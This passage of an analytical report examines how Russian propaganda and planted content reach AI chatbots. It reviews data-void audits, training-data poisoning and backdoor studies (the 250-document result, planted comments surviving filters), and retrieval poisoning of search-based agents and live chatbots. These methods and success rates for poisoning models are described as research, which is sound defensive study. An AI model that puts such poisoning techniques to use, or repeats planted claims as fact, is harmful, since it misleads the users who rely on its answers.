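Alyukov and colleagues compared two explanations for a chatbot's use of Kremlin-linked material. If LLM grooming works, the mass of pro-Russian text should affect answers generally, and links to Pravda sites should appear for both broad and narrow questions. If data voids are the cause, the links should appear almost only where reliable coverage is missing. Grooming also depends on publishing a claim many times, whereas one page may be enough in a data void because it has no competition.

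The results fit the data-void explanation better. All 34 answers with Pravda links were among the 320 answers to the ten narrow prompts. None of the 96 answers to the three broad prompts contained a Pravda link. Only four of the 34 used the link to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, and about a third presented the Pravda site as one side in "conflicting reports". UTS (2025), a University of Technology Sydney post about a small test of ChatGPT and Copilot, similarly reports that a broad question about Russia's motives led to sources such as Reuters, *The Guardian* and the UN.

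Nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. Copilot gave 80 of the 320 answers to narrow prompts, so it must have linked to the network in around two out of five of its answers, while the other three chatbots almost never did. All four faced the same gaps in coverage, so a data void makes a bad citation possible, but whether a chatbot produces one depends a good deal on how the developer has built the search tool and which sources it accepts.

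The study is less persuasive as evidence against deliberate manipulation. It argues that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas the Pravda sites translate and copy pro-Kremlin material of every kind. But a network that copies everything also covers the niche topics, and its operator doesn't need to find the gaps first. Flooding the web may therefore be an easy way to fill data voids. VIGINUM's observation that the French site could top Google's results for rare searches fits this well. NewsGuard doesn't seem to have regarded the two explanations as rivals, since its co-chief executive had blamed data voids months before the audit (Crovitz, in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*).

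Alyukov and colleagues recommend more support for journalism and academic research to fill the gaps. That would help with neglected subjects, but reporters can't write in advance about an invented event such as the capture of Velnitsa.

Reporting can also be scarce for AI systems when it is plentiful for people. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, cites a finding that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their articles. State media mostly don't block them. This might explain why Claude cited Pravda when FDD's researchers asked for the latest casualty figures in the Ukraine war. That citation is hard to explain by a data void, because the war is widely reported. The researchers found no Pravda page in Google's first 100 results for the same question, but this comparison is limited because FDD says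 Claude searches with Brave, which has a different index.

FDD's main result also shows that findings depend heavily on which sources a researcher counts. In late 2025, FDD put about 180 questions on three conflicts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and 57% of the answers cited "state-aligned propaganda". FDD's experts classified the sources by hand and included Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, in that category. Al Jazeera alone received 228 citations. Pravda and TASS, the Russian state news agency, appeared in answers to 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counted only sources attributed to the Russian state and found them in 18% of 300 answers. Only two links led to the Pravda network. The NATO research center also found a low share of Pravda links.

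When chatbots cite Russian propaganda, they mostly seem to cite better-known Russian outlets. But counting links may miss some of the Pravda network's influence. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, and researchers had to infer the model's sources from the wording of its answers. A copied story can also reach a chatbot through Wikipedia or another intermediate site, in which case the chatbot will link to that site.

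### Why the audits cannot separate training from retrieval

NewsGuard's report describes the network as infiltrating the material that chatbots retrieve, but it also explains grooming as the saturation of training data. An audit can't easily show which route produced an answer, because it records only the question and the answer, and a model may produce the same sentence from a page it has just retrieved or from data it was trained on months ago.

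Timing can indicate whether an answer came from a search or from training. One of NewsGuard's questions was about a staged video of Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. A chatbot cited a Pravda article about it dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March. A claim that recent almost certainly came from a search, and the same goes for Volnoye. The source is harder to determine for older claims. Flyingpenguin criticizes Demos for attributing its results to retrieval without checking whether the models had learned the foundation's stories in training. The objection is reasonable, but the 437 different links that Demos collected suggest that many answers drew on a search.

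The Manchester and Bern results hint that the chatbots' false answers may not come from the Pravda sites. Gemini confirmed false claims in 13.5% of its answers in both cities, giving 14 of the 21 such answers in the whole study, but almost all the links to Pravda came from Copilot. Gemini may have learned the claims in training, retrieved them without citing them, made up an answer, or been led by the wording of the question. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't rule out invention, but they think it unlikely to explain everything because several chatbots supported the same false claims in response to the same prompts.

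The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models with web search switched off, which removes one of the two routes by which web content can reach a chatbot's answers. It asked them 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. Anthropic's Claude models took the top places, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model did the scoring, which could have biased the results, but experts at the Estonian group Propastop validated it. The Global Disinformation Index also found that Claude did better than Mistral when both could search the web. Claude's advantage probably comes largely from how Anthropic trained it to treat doubtful claims, since it did better in the Index's test despite reading more Russian state-aligned sites than Mistral.

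Even a test without search can't show that anyone planted the text behind a bad answer, because Russian talking points are common in ordinary Russian news, in books and in Western reports that quote them. It is also hard to infer what went into a model's training from its slant. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four open models built on the same base, some adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when asked in Russian, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most firmly.

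The language of the question can affect a chatbot's answer as much as the choice of model. In a seven-question audit by the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi, described in Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, the Chinese model DeepSeek was fully accurate in English and Ukrainian, but 29% of its Russian answers used Kremlin terms such as "special military operation". That is probably two of seven answers, too few for the percentage to mean much. Training on ordinary Russian text could also produce such a difference without any deliberate flooding of the web.

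A more direct approach is to test whether a model can reproduce planted text. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot training, the first sentence of a 2023 RT article about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. DFRLab also tried articles from Reliable Russian News, a site in the Doppelgänger campaign with nearly 10,000 archived pages, and could not get the model to reproduce any of them. So having many pages in the archive doesn't ensure that a model memorizes them. A model that can complete RT's text may also still answer correctly when asked about the laboratories.

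DFRLab couldn't run this test for the Pravda network, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The low 2024 count makes training an unlikely source of Pravda's English material in the chatbots that NewsGuard tested in early 2025, unless their developers had collected many more pages with their own crawlers. This reasoning doesn't apply to models trained since then. A better audit would ask one model the same questions with search on and off, using claims that had appeared only on the Pravda sites before the model's training ended. None of the four audits in the table did this.

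### What happens when the sites are gone

If particular websites cause the false answers, blocking them should reduce how often those answers occur. The Global Disinformation Index tested this on Claude by blocking 191 sites. The block cut the number of answers whose search results included those sites from 30 of 34 to one, but agreement with the false claims did not measurably fall. Claude agreed in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

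NewsGuard had predicted something like this in 2025, arguing that blocking every Pravda site would leave the original Russian sources in place and that the network would keep adding new addresses. Claude may have found the same stories on sites that weren't on the list, or it may have agreed because of how the question was worded or because it had learned the claim in training. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. It was also very small, with 34 answers in each condition. The researchers could have been confident of an effect only if agreement had dropped by more than half, so a modest benefit is still possible.

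NewsGuard reports a much better result with a different method, which combines data about unreliable sources with a database of false claims. In *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection*, its chief operating officer says that in an experiment the two together "completely eliminated" false claims from the answers, whereas the ten leading chatbots repeated Russian disinformation for one in five of the same prompts. Checking the claim probably works better than checking the address because the claim stays the same when it moves to a new site. But NewsGuard sells this data, and a database of known falsehoods can't help with stories that nobody has debunked yet, which are the ones the Global Disinformation Index found chatbots handle worst.

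### How many people see such answers

All these percentages come from questions that researchers wrote. The most direct attempt to estimate what ordinary users see is the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, which arrives at 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month in the EU. The calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply each country's population by the share of people who use chatbots for news, and treat the result as the number of news-related visits in a month.
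2. Multiply this by Ukraine's share of news searches, as estimated from Google Trends.
3. Multiply by the average number of prompts that people enter per visit to a chatbot.
4. Multiply by 18%, the share of answers citing Russian state-attributed sources in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study.

The first three steps imply about 2.8 million chatbot answers on Ukraine a month. The organization points out that this could well be too low, because it assumes that each person who gets news from chatbots does so only once a month. Using Google searches to estimate what people ask chatbots could make the figure too high or too low.

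The weakest assumption is in the last step, which applies the overall rate of 18% to the public. Maristany de las Casas wrote a third of his questions neutrally, a third with a bias toward Russia's view, and a third as demands for sources to support a fixed opinion, such as a request for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks in Europe. Russian sources appeared in 11% of the answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for the demands. The overall rate would apply to the public only if real users asked these three kinds of question in roughly equal numbers. Using the neutral rate instead lowers the estimate to about 308,000 answers a month.

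Even that number counts all citations, including those in answers that reject the Russian claim, and it includes outlets such as RT and Sputnik that write for human audiences. The American Sunlight Project wanted to measure exposure to "groomed outputs". For the Pravda network, the same study gives a far smaller rate of two links in 300 answers, which would mean at most about 19,000 answers a month. The organization calls its figure of half a million a conservative baseline, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as a minimum.

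Web traffic provides evidence that doesn't depend on which questions someone chooses to ask chatbots. *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*, an article from the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal, reports an analysis of visits to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin media between October and December 2025. Chatbots sent these sites at least 300,000 visits from users worldwide. ChatGPT sent RT more than 88,000 visits, a tiny part of RT's audience. Claude supplied nearly 10% of incoming clicks to News Pravda, but the network's sites have so few readers that this may not be many people.

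These are real users, but the count leaves out everyone who read an answer and didn't click. It also includes people who wanted to read RT and asked a chatbot to find it. This is fairly easy to do: The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots give users access to sanctioned Russian outlets. AI companies could replace much of this guesswork with figures from their own records, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that they publish aggregated data on what people ask.

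## False claims planted in training data

Audits of finished chatbots can't separate what a model learned in training from what it found in a search. Researchers can isolate what comes from training by building small models themselves, with false text mixed into the training data and no connection to the web. These experiments study data poisoning, the practice of placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves.

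An attacker may plant a backdoor, which is behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase. For example, a model might answer normally until a prompt contains a certain meaningless string of letters, and then produce gibberish. An attacker may instead try to shift the model's answers in general, so that everyone who asks about a subject gets a slanted answer. A propagandist needs the general shift, because ordinary users won't type a secret phrase. But the most quoted result in this field, that 250 documents are enough to poison a model, is about backdoors.

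### The 250 documents

Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get material into a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to do it. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and developers download the pictures later, often long after the list was made. By then some of the domain names have expired and are for sale. With $60, the researchers could have taken control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. They also found that vandalism on Wikipedia could enter the copies that developers train on, even if an editor removed it a few minutes later. They knew of no real attack of this kind.

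In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether the effects of poisoning outlast post-training. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and poisoned 0.1% of the training data. Three of their four attacks still measurably affected the finished chatbots. One was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, and another was a backdoor that made it repeat its confidential instructions. The third caused a general shift toward favoring one product over a rival, or toward false claims such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. The fourth, a backdoor meant to switch off safety training, failed.

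For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, a 0.1% share is 10 billion tokens, or 20 million articles of 500 tokens each, more than five times the Pravda network's total output. Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could reach this share by altering Wikipedia on a large scale, but a publisher relying on its own articles would find it very hard. They tried smaller shares only with the gibberish backdoor, which still worked at 0.001%.

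Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, made backdoors look much easier to plant. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began as ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every model size, and with 100 it did not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents (about 420,000 tokens) made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' data. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. The researchers found the same pattern for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

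They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that backdoors planted early in training can survive later training on clean data. The backdoors persisted more strongly in larger models, up to the 4 billion parameters tested.

### Why a war differs from a trigger phrase

This doesn't mean that 250 articles could make a model deny the Bucha massacre. A trigger phrase usually occurs nowhere else in the training data, so no other documents contradict the poisoned ones. False articles about the massacre would have to outweigh all the news reports on it. Producing gibberish also doesn't contradict anything the model has learned about the world.

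In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) measured the effect of true and false statements competing in training data. They paired each of 52 well-established facts, such as which animal runs fastest, with a plausible falsehood, then trained existing models further on a mixture of true and false statements about those facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of cases. This rose to 27–33% when half the statements were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. The exact percentages are specific to this artificial setup, in which the extra training consisted only of such statements. Still, the results suggest that for a heavily reported war, the number of false articles matters less than their share of everything written about it.

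Past coverage of a fact may not be enough to keep a model from learning a false version of it. In the same experiment, the models' answers shifted more on common, concrete facts than on specialized ones, although the common facts had presumably appeared far more often in the original training data. True statements may have to keep appearing in new training data, as true statements about the war in Ukraine do.

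Velnitsa is like a trigger phrase in that it rarely appears in training data, whereas a war is widely covered. If no other text mentions who controls the town, a few hundred reworded reports could be all the model has to learn from. Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors, so applying their number to false claims is a guess, but it would be most likely to hold in a data void like this one.

### How many planted comments survive

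In all these experiments the researchers put the poisoned text straight into the training data. A propagandist has to publish it and hope that it gets there. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments left on other people's websites. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead they inserted comments into saved pages from Common Crawl and ran the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

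- 0.034, the share of crawled pages that have comments
- 0.719, the chance that the comment is still there after software has extracted the page's text
- 0.055, the chance that the page then passes the filters

The last figure is itself the product of three pass rates. Of the pages with comments, 28.8% passed the rules on length, symbols and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the test for English, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed the quality filter.

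Together, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 gives about 0.0013, or 0.13%. An attacker would therefore need roughly 190,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.0013) to end up with 250 poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible for automated software.

The estimate of 190,000 attempts includes landing on pages with no comments, which happens 97% of the time. About 4% of posted comments would survive (0.719 × 0.055), so 250 survivors would take around 6,300 posted comments. But fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and the estimate leaves out sites' spam filters and moderators who delete comments before a crawler arrives. It also depends on one developer's filters. The true number of attempts could be well above or below 190,000.

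A more serious problem is that the target of 250 documents comes from experiments with gibberish, while the survival rate comes from readable questions and answers. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues imitated this step, 65.3% of plain claims that one thing was better than another survived, compared with 1.2% of the gibberish. Rewriting therefore removes nearly all of the kind of text for which 250 documents are known to be enough, and no experiment has established how many documents are needed for the plain claims that mostly survive.

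Having a language model reword the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, did not significantly increase the share that survived. Automated advertising does not work for an attacker either, because the ad text almost never appears in the part of the page that crawlers save. The researchers found no text ads among more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl.

### What remains after instruction tuning

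Graf and colleagues also trained models on such comments to test the effect. The comments favored one company over a rival, for example Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. The researchers then showed each model pairs of new sentences that differed only in which company they praised, and recorded which the model rated as more probable. A model with no preference would score about 50%. They repeated the test after instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example conversations. These conversations contained no poisoned text. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters.

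| Poisoned share of training text | Preference for the favored company before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Poisoned text making up 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, raised the preference by 11.2 points. That is a large effect for so little text, but only 2.3 points remained after instruction tuning. With a hundred times as much poisoned text, hardly more remained. The remaining effect doesn't grow steadily with the amount of poisoned text, so part of it may be noise.

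These figures are for comments written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which resembles the format of a chatbot's later training but not that of propaganda articles. When the researchers removed the speaker labels and used plain text, at a share of 0.1%, the effect before instruction tuning was almost as large (18.2 points). After instruction tuning, the largest model showed no preference for the favored company.

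Larger models also kept less of the effect. At the 0.1% share, the smallest model retained about 40% of its shift after instruction tuning, and the two largest retained less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for backdoors. The difference may arise because ordinary post-training changes how a model answers ordinary questions but never includes the trigger, so it leaves the backdoor intact. Post-training does not reliably remove a general shift, however, since the one Zhang and colleagues induced survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

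*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used real Facebook posts that falsely said police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The researchers continued training a Qwen model on additional text, including 100 misleading passages that made up 1.76% of it. Afterwards, 15 of the model's 36 answers about the fires mentioned arrests for arson, although most of the prompts had not mentioned arson. Only 3 of 36 answers did so after training on correct posts, and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

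Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183. The other 8 repeated the story with a different number, such as 13 or 133. An audit that checked only for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers. Direct questions can also exaggerate the damage. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France. The models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests. But in a guessing game that picked a city based on their yes-or-no answers, false capitals came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with truthfully trained models.

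### What this means for flooding

The success of a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents in the training data. These experiments leave open whether a general shift depends on the number or the share, which matters a good deal to whether flooding can work through training. Graf and colleagues kept the share constant while increasing the size of both the model and its training data, so their larger models were trained on more poisoned text. At a share of 0.001%, the smallest model was trained on about 26,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 3 points, while the largest was trained on about 520,000 and shifted by 11.2. Either the greater number of poisoned tokens or the larger model could explain the difference.

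The number of attempts an attacker needs depends heavily on whether the share of poisoned data or its absolute amount matters. If the share matters, poisoning 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token training set takes 100 million tokens. At about 50 tokens per comment, that is 2 million surviving comments and about 1.5 billion attempts. If the absolute amount matters, 520,000 tokens might be enough, which would take about 8 million attempts. Both estimates are for a single claim and describe the effect before instruction tuning.

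The Pravda network falls far short of the larger requirement. DFRLab found roughly 40,000 pages from its English site in Common Crawl, which would come to about 20 million tokens, assuming 500 per page. That is 0.0002% of 10 trillion, even if every page passed the filters, and the pages cover many different stories. Duplicate filtering would reduce the network's share further, although it made no difference to the planted comments, because each was on a different page. Training on the network's pages is therefore unlikely to have changed models much on subjects that many others write about in English.

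Governments that control their country's press are in a stronger position, because they can supply much of the text on a subject and suppress the rest. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open training dataset matched material from Chinese state media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the proportion was as high as 24%. The researchers then trained Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, further on state media articles. After training on only 6,400 articles, the model gave answers to political questions in Chinese that were more favorable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons.

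Commercial models' answers are consistent with state media in the training data influencing them. Human raters judged answers about China's leaders and institutions to be more favorable in Chinese than in English in 75.3% of comparisons. The same kind of difference appeared across 37 countries, with more favorable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. But censorship also removes criticism from other writing in those languages, so state articles may not be the only cause. The researchers acknowledged in Good Authority that none of their studies could prove the claim by itself. Chinese state media write mainly for people, so this isn't LLM grooming, but the publisher's intent doesn't change how training affects a model.

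Influencing training data takes far less text in smaller languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted state media in large open training datasets and found that they supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, compared with 0.19% in English crawls from 2025. The count includes independent public broadcasters, but government-controlled outlets accounted for nearly 60% of the state media pages in both languages. A publisher who added a few hundred thousand articles in such a language could supply a noticeable share of the text a model learns from in that language, as Graf and colleagues also warn. The effect would probably be strongest for people who ask questions in that language. Waight and colleagues found that the effect of Chinese state media spread to other languages, but mostly to those with similar writing systems.

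These numbers don't apply directly to the leading commercial models. The largest model in the comment experiments had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 52 billion tokens, whereas developers train commercial models on trillions. Its post-training was also much simpler than a commercial chatbot's. If larger models continue to lose more of a planted preference, the leading ones may keep almost none of it, but a trend across five small models can't establish that. Developers may also remove propaganda before training, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes for Russian-language text, and most don't publish their filters.

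Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own training data and check which ones survive to the end of training. Developers could test for a general shift in a model's answers in the same way, by planting an invented preference between two fictional brands. That test would be closer to what a propagandist is trying to do.

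## False claims planted in pages that AI systems look up

Retrieval poisoning means placing text where an AI system will look it up, in order to change the system's answer. It doesn't alter the model itself, so the publisher doesn't have to wait months for the next training run. The planted text only has to be among the few passages the system retrieves for a particular question, so it can change the answer even if most of what has been written on the subject contradicts it.

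### Two conditions for success

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a planted text has to achieve in systems that answer from a fixed collection of documents. In these systems, a program called a retriever converts the question and each document into lists of numbers that roughly represent their meaning, then passes the documents closest to the question to the language model. The attacker chooses a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as Tim Cook.

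A planted text must be similar enough to the question for the retriever to select it (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to the false answer (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict, since a copy of the question would match perfectly but contain no answer. Earlier researchers had produced strings of random characters that retrievers selected for many different questions but that couldn't steer a model toward a particular answer. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each text in two parts, one to match the question and one to supply the false answer.

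Researchers wrote five texts per question that matched the question and supported a false answer. When they added these to a collection of 2,681,468 documents, the model gave the false answer to 97% of the questions. The attacker needed no access to the model, the retriever or the other documents. The millions of genuine documents offered little protection because the model receives only the few that most closely match the question. If a system retrieves five documents per question, five well-matched false texts can displace all the genuine ones.

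The web is harder to poison than a collection the attacker can write to directly. Zou and colleagues put their texts straight into the collection, and argued that a real attacker could do much the same by editing Wikipedia. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov object that outsiders usually can't write to a curated collection, and that a search engine may ignore a web page however well it matches the question. They point out that getting pages into ordinary search results is difficult enough to support an industry worth more than $80 billion a year.

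### Placement, volume and data voids

Whether an AI system retrieves a text from the web depends heavily on which site carries it. Liu and colleagues ran a matched comparison covering five little-known travel destinations. Every time, the article on the site that AI search tools already favored appeared in the tools' answers first. The team then kept adding articles on the other sites, and in the best case it took 20 before one appeared in any tool's answers.

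Posting more articles on a favored site brings more citations, with diminishing returns. The same team posted between one and 20 articles about invented devices on Sohu, a Chinese web portal. A single article led to 24 citations across ten tools, and 20 articles led to 128, about five times as many. The comparison is rough because the team used a different device for each number of articles. Still, volume seems to matter less in search than in training, because further copies mostly give a search tool more chances to find one.

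A data void makes both conditions easier to meet, because few search results compete with the planted page and the model reads nothing that contradicts it. The main experiment by Liu and colleagues fits this explanation, though not perfectly. The team posted articles on an invented method for rocket fuel tanks called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", on the fictional keyboard, and on whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. They then asked the ten tools the same five questions about each subject every day for a week.

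Eight tools cited the articles about the protocol, but only three cited the articles about programmers, and three cited those about the keyboard. The gap remains if we count only the answers each tool gave from the day it first cited the articles onward. Of these answers, 63% of those about the protocol cited the articles and 32% repeated a planted detail. For programmers, a subject on which much had already been written, the figures were 19% and 3.5%.

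The keyboard result is harder to explain, because the keyboard was just as fictitious as the protocol. The likely reason is that a data void depends on the question asked rather than on the subject. The questions about the protocol started with a request for a definition, which no other page contained. The questions about the keyboard were about comparing and buying, and many pages discuss real keyboards. The researchers say they can't isolate the cause, because the subject, the competing pages and the type of question all changed together.

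Planting worked more often in a follow-up. The team invented ten more things, including a snack shop, a television show and a theme park, and posted one article about each on three sites. Nine of the ten appeared in answers within a week. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the tools apparently mistook for something else. Of the 2,100 answers, 32% cited an article and 29% repeated a planted detail. DeepSeek cited nothing in either round. The follow-up used the three sites that had worked best before, so a publisher without that knowledge would probably do worse.

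The team deleted the main experiment's articles after 11 days, but four days later Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, was still citing the ones about the protocol. The researchers avoided politics, health and finance for ethical reasons, so their rates may not apply to subjects that developers handle more carefully.

### Thirteen words in a search result

A publisher can add a comment to a page that AI systems already use instead of working to get a new page noticed. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested this on research agents, which run many searches for one question and then write a report with sources. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics, such as canceling a Comcast subscription or finding Mexican food near Austin, to three open-source agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Within a topic, the same Reddit threads and YouTube videos kept coming up however the user worded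 the question.

The researchers used software to intercept the search results and posted nothing online. Whenever the results included the community page that an agent retrieved most often for a topic, the software added about 13 words promoting something that didn't exist. In one case it added praise for a fictitious restaurant called Sol Azteca, and the agent told the user in its report that the restaurant was "highly recommended".

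| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports naming the invented thing, out of all runs | Reports naming it, out of runs that retrieved the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The first column of figures measures the retrieval condition and the last measures the generation condition. Multiplying the two gives the middle column, which is the share of all reports that named the invented thing. That share was 22–37%, lower than the study's best-known result of 38–51%, which comes from the last column.

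The 13 words were added to the search result itself, a snippet of about 25 words, so they made up roughly a third of what the agent read from that page. A real search engine selects which words of a page to show, and might well omit a comment at the bottom of a long thread. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which the agents read whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with some 130 planted words at the end. Agents that retrieved an altered thread named the invented thing in 30–53% of reports. So the attack can work without a snippet that includes the planted words, but this version used ten times as many planted words and altered three threads per topic.

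Other features of the test favored the attacker. The researchers chose the target pages from the agents' own search records, and the program that wrote the planted text had seen 80% of the questions. They didn't test whether moderators would remove the comments. They also counted every report that contained the invented name, even if the report warned against it.

Altering three search results instead of one mainly made agents more likely to retrieve an altered page. For OmniThink, the share of runs that did so rose from 57% to 79%. Among runs that retrieved at least one altered page, the share of reports naming the invented thing rose by only 4 to 11 percentage points. Repetition may therefore make a claim somewhat more convincing to a model, but in this test a single mention accounted for most of the effect.

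The topic mattered more. When STORM retrieved the page, its report always named an invented roadside assistance service but never an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect models are more skeptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. Such differences between topics are uncertain because each topic had an average of only 16 questions.

After an early version of the paper came out, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said people were already planting comments there for AI systems to find. Zhang and colleagues then simulated the attack on Co-STORM with 460 questions adapted from posts in such communities. Co-STORM retrieved an altered page for 21.5% of the questions and named a nonexistent supplement in 10% of all reports.

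Nobody has tested how the leading commercial agents would respond, because that would require posting false text on real sites. Their exposure seems to differ widely. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from community sites, while OpenAI's agent took 0.4% (three of 748). Agents can also read pages that they don't cite, so these figures are a minimum estimate of their exposure.

Blocking all community sites would stop this attack, and it lowered the average quality score of Co-STORM's reports only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still consider the loss serious, arguing that such scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and miss much of the value of first-hand advice. Filters that flag unnatural wording worked poorly because the planted text was more fluent than genuine comments.

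### A hot-dog champion and a fitness tracker

Two public demonstrations on live chatbots were much less systematic than these studies, but they show how little work it can take to exploit a data void. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, published a page on his little-visited personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. He told Pierre-Louis, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that search interest in the subject was a flat line, which made the subject easy to dominate.

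Germain's success with his own site is an exception to the finding about placement, since 40 posts on a self-hosted blog went uncited for a week in the Fudan test. Search engines may have ranked his site higher, or his page may have been cited because it had no competition.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later wrote an article naming herself the champion, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. Germain thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, a correction can make a chatbot more likely to repeat a false claim, because it adds another prominent page that mentions it.

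China's state broadcaster CCTV staged the other demonstration for its consumer rights show on March 15, 2026. An industry insider invented a fitness tracker called the Apollo-9 and entered its made-up features, such as "quantum entanglement sensing", into software bought on a shopping site. The software wrote promotional articles and posted two of them on accounts he had prepared. When asked about the Apollo-9 two hours later, a chatbot repeated the invented features and recommended the tracker for middle-aged and older people, according to Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”*, which carries CCTV's text.

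That question contained the product's name, so only the planted articles could answer it. A shopper who had never heard of the Apollo-9 would ask for a good fitness tracker, and the planted articles would then have to compete with reviews of real trackers. The insider had the program post 11 more articles over three days: eight "expert tests", two industry rankings and one user review. Two chatbots then recommended the Apollo-9 when asked the general question. This result is more worrying because the question didn't mention the product. But CCTV didn't name the chatbots or say how many others it had tried, so the success rate is unknown.

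China Media Project (2026), a research group that studies Chinese media, reports that state media call this trade "AI poisoning" and describes it as embedding hidden instructions. But the broadcast shows only articles with false content, which the chatbots treated as information.

### Where optimization ends and poisoning begins

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the industry's name for shaping web content so that AI systems find, cite and repeat it. Much of it is harmless. A hotel, for example, becomes easier for a chatbot to find and quote when it states its prices clearly, answers common questions on its website and links to independent reviews. Liu and colleagues found 13 companies that offer GEO services. Advertised prices in the English-language market ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month.

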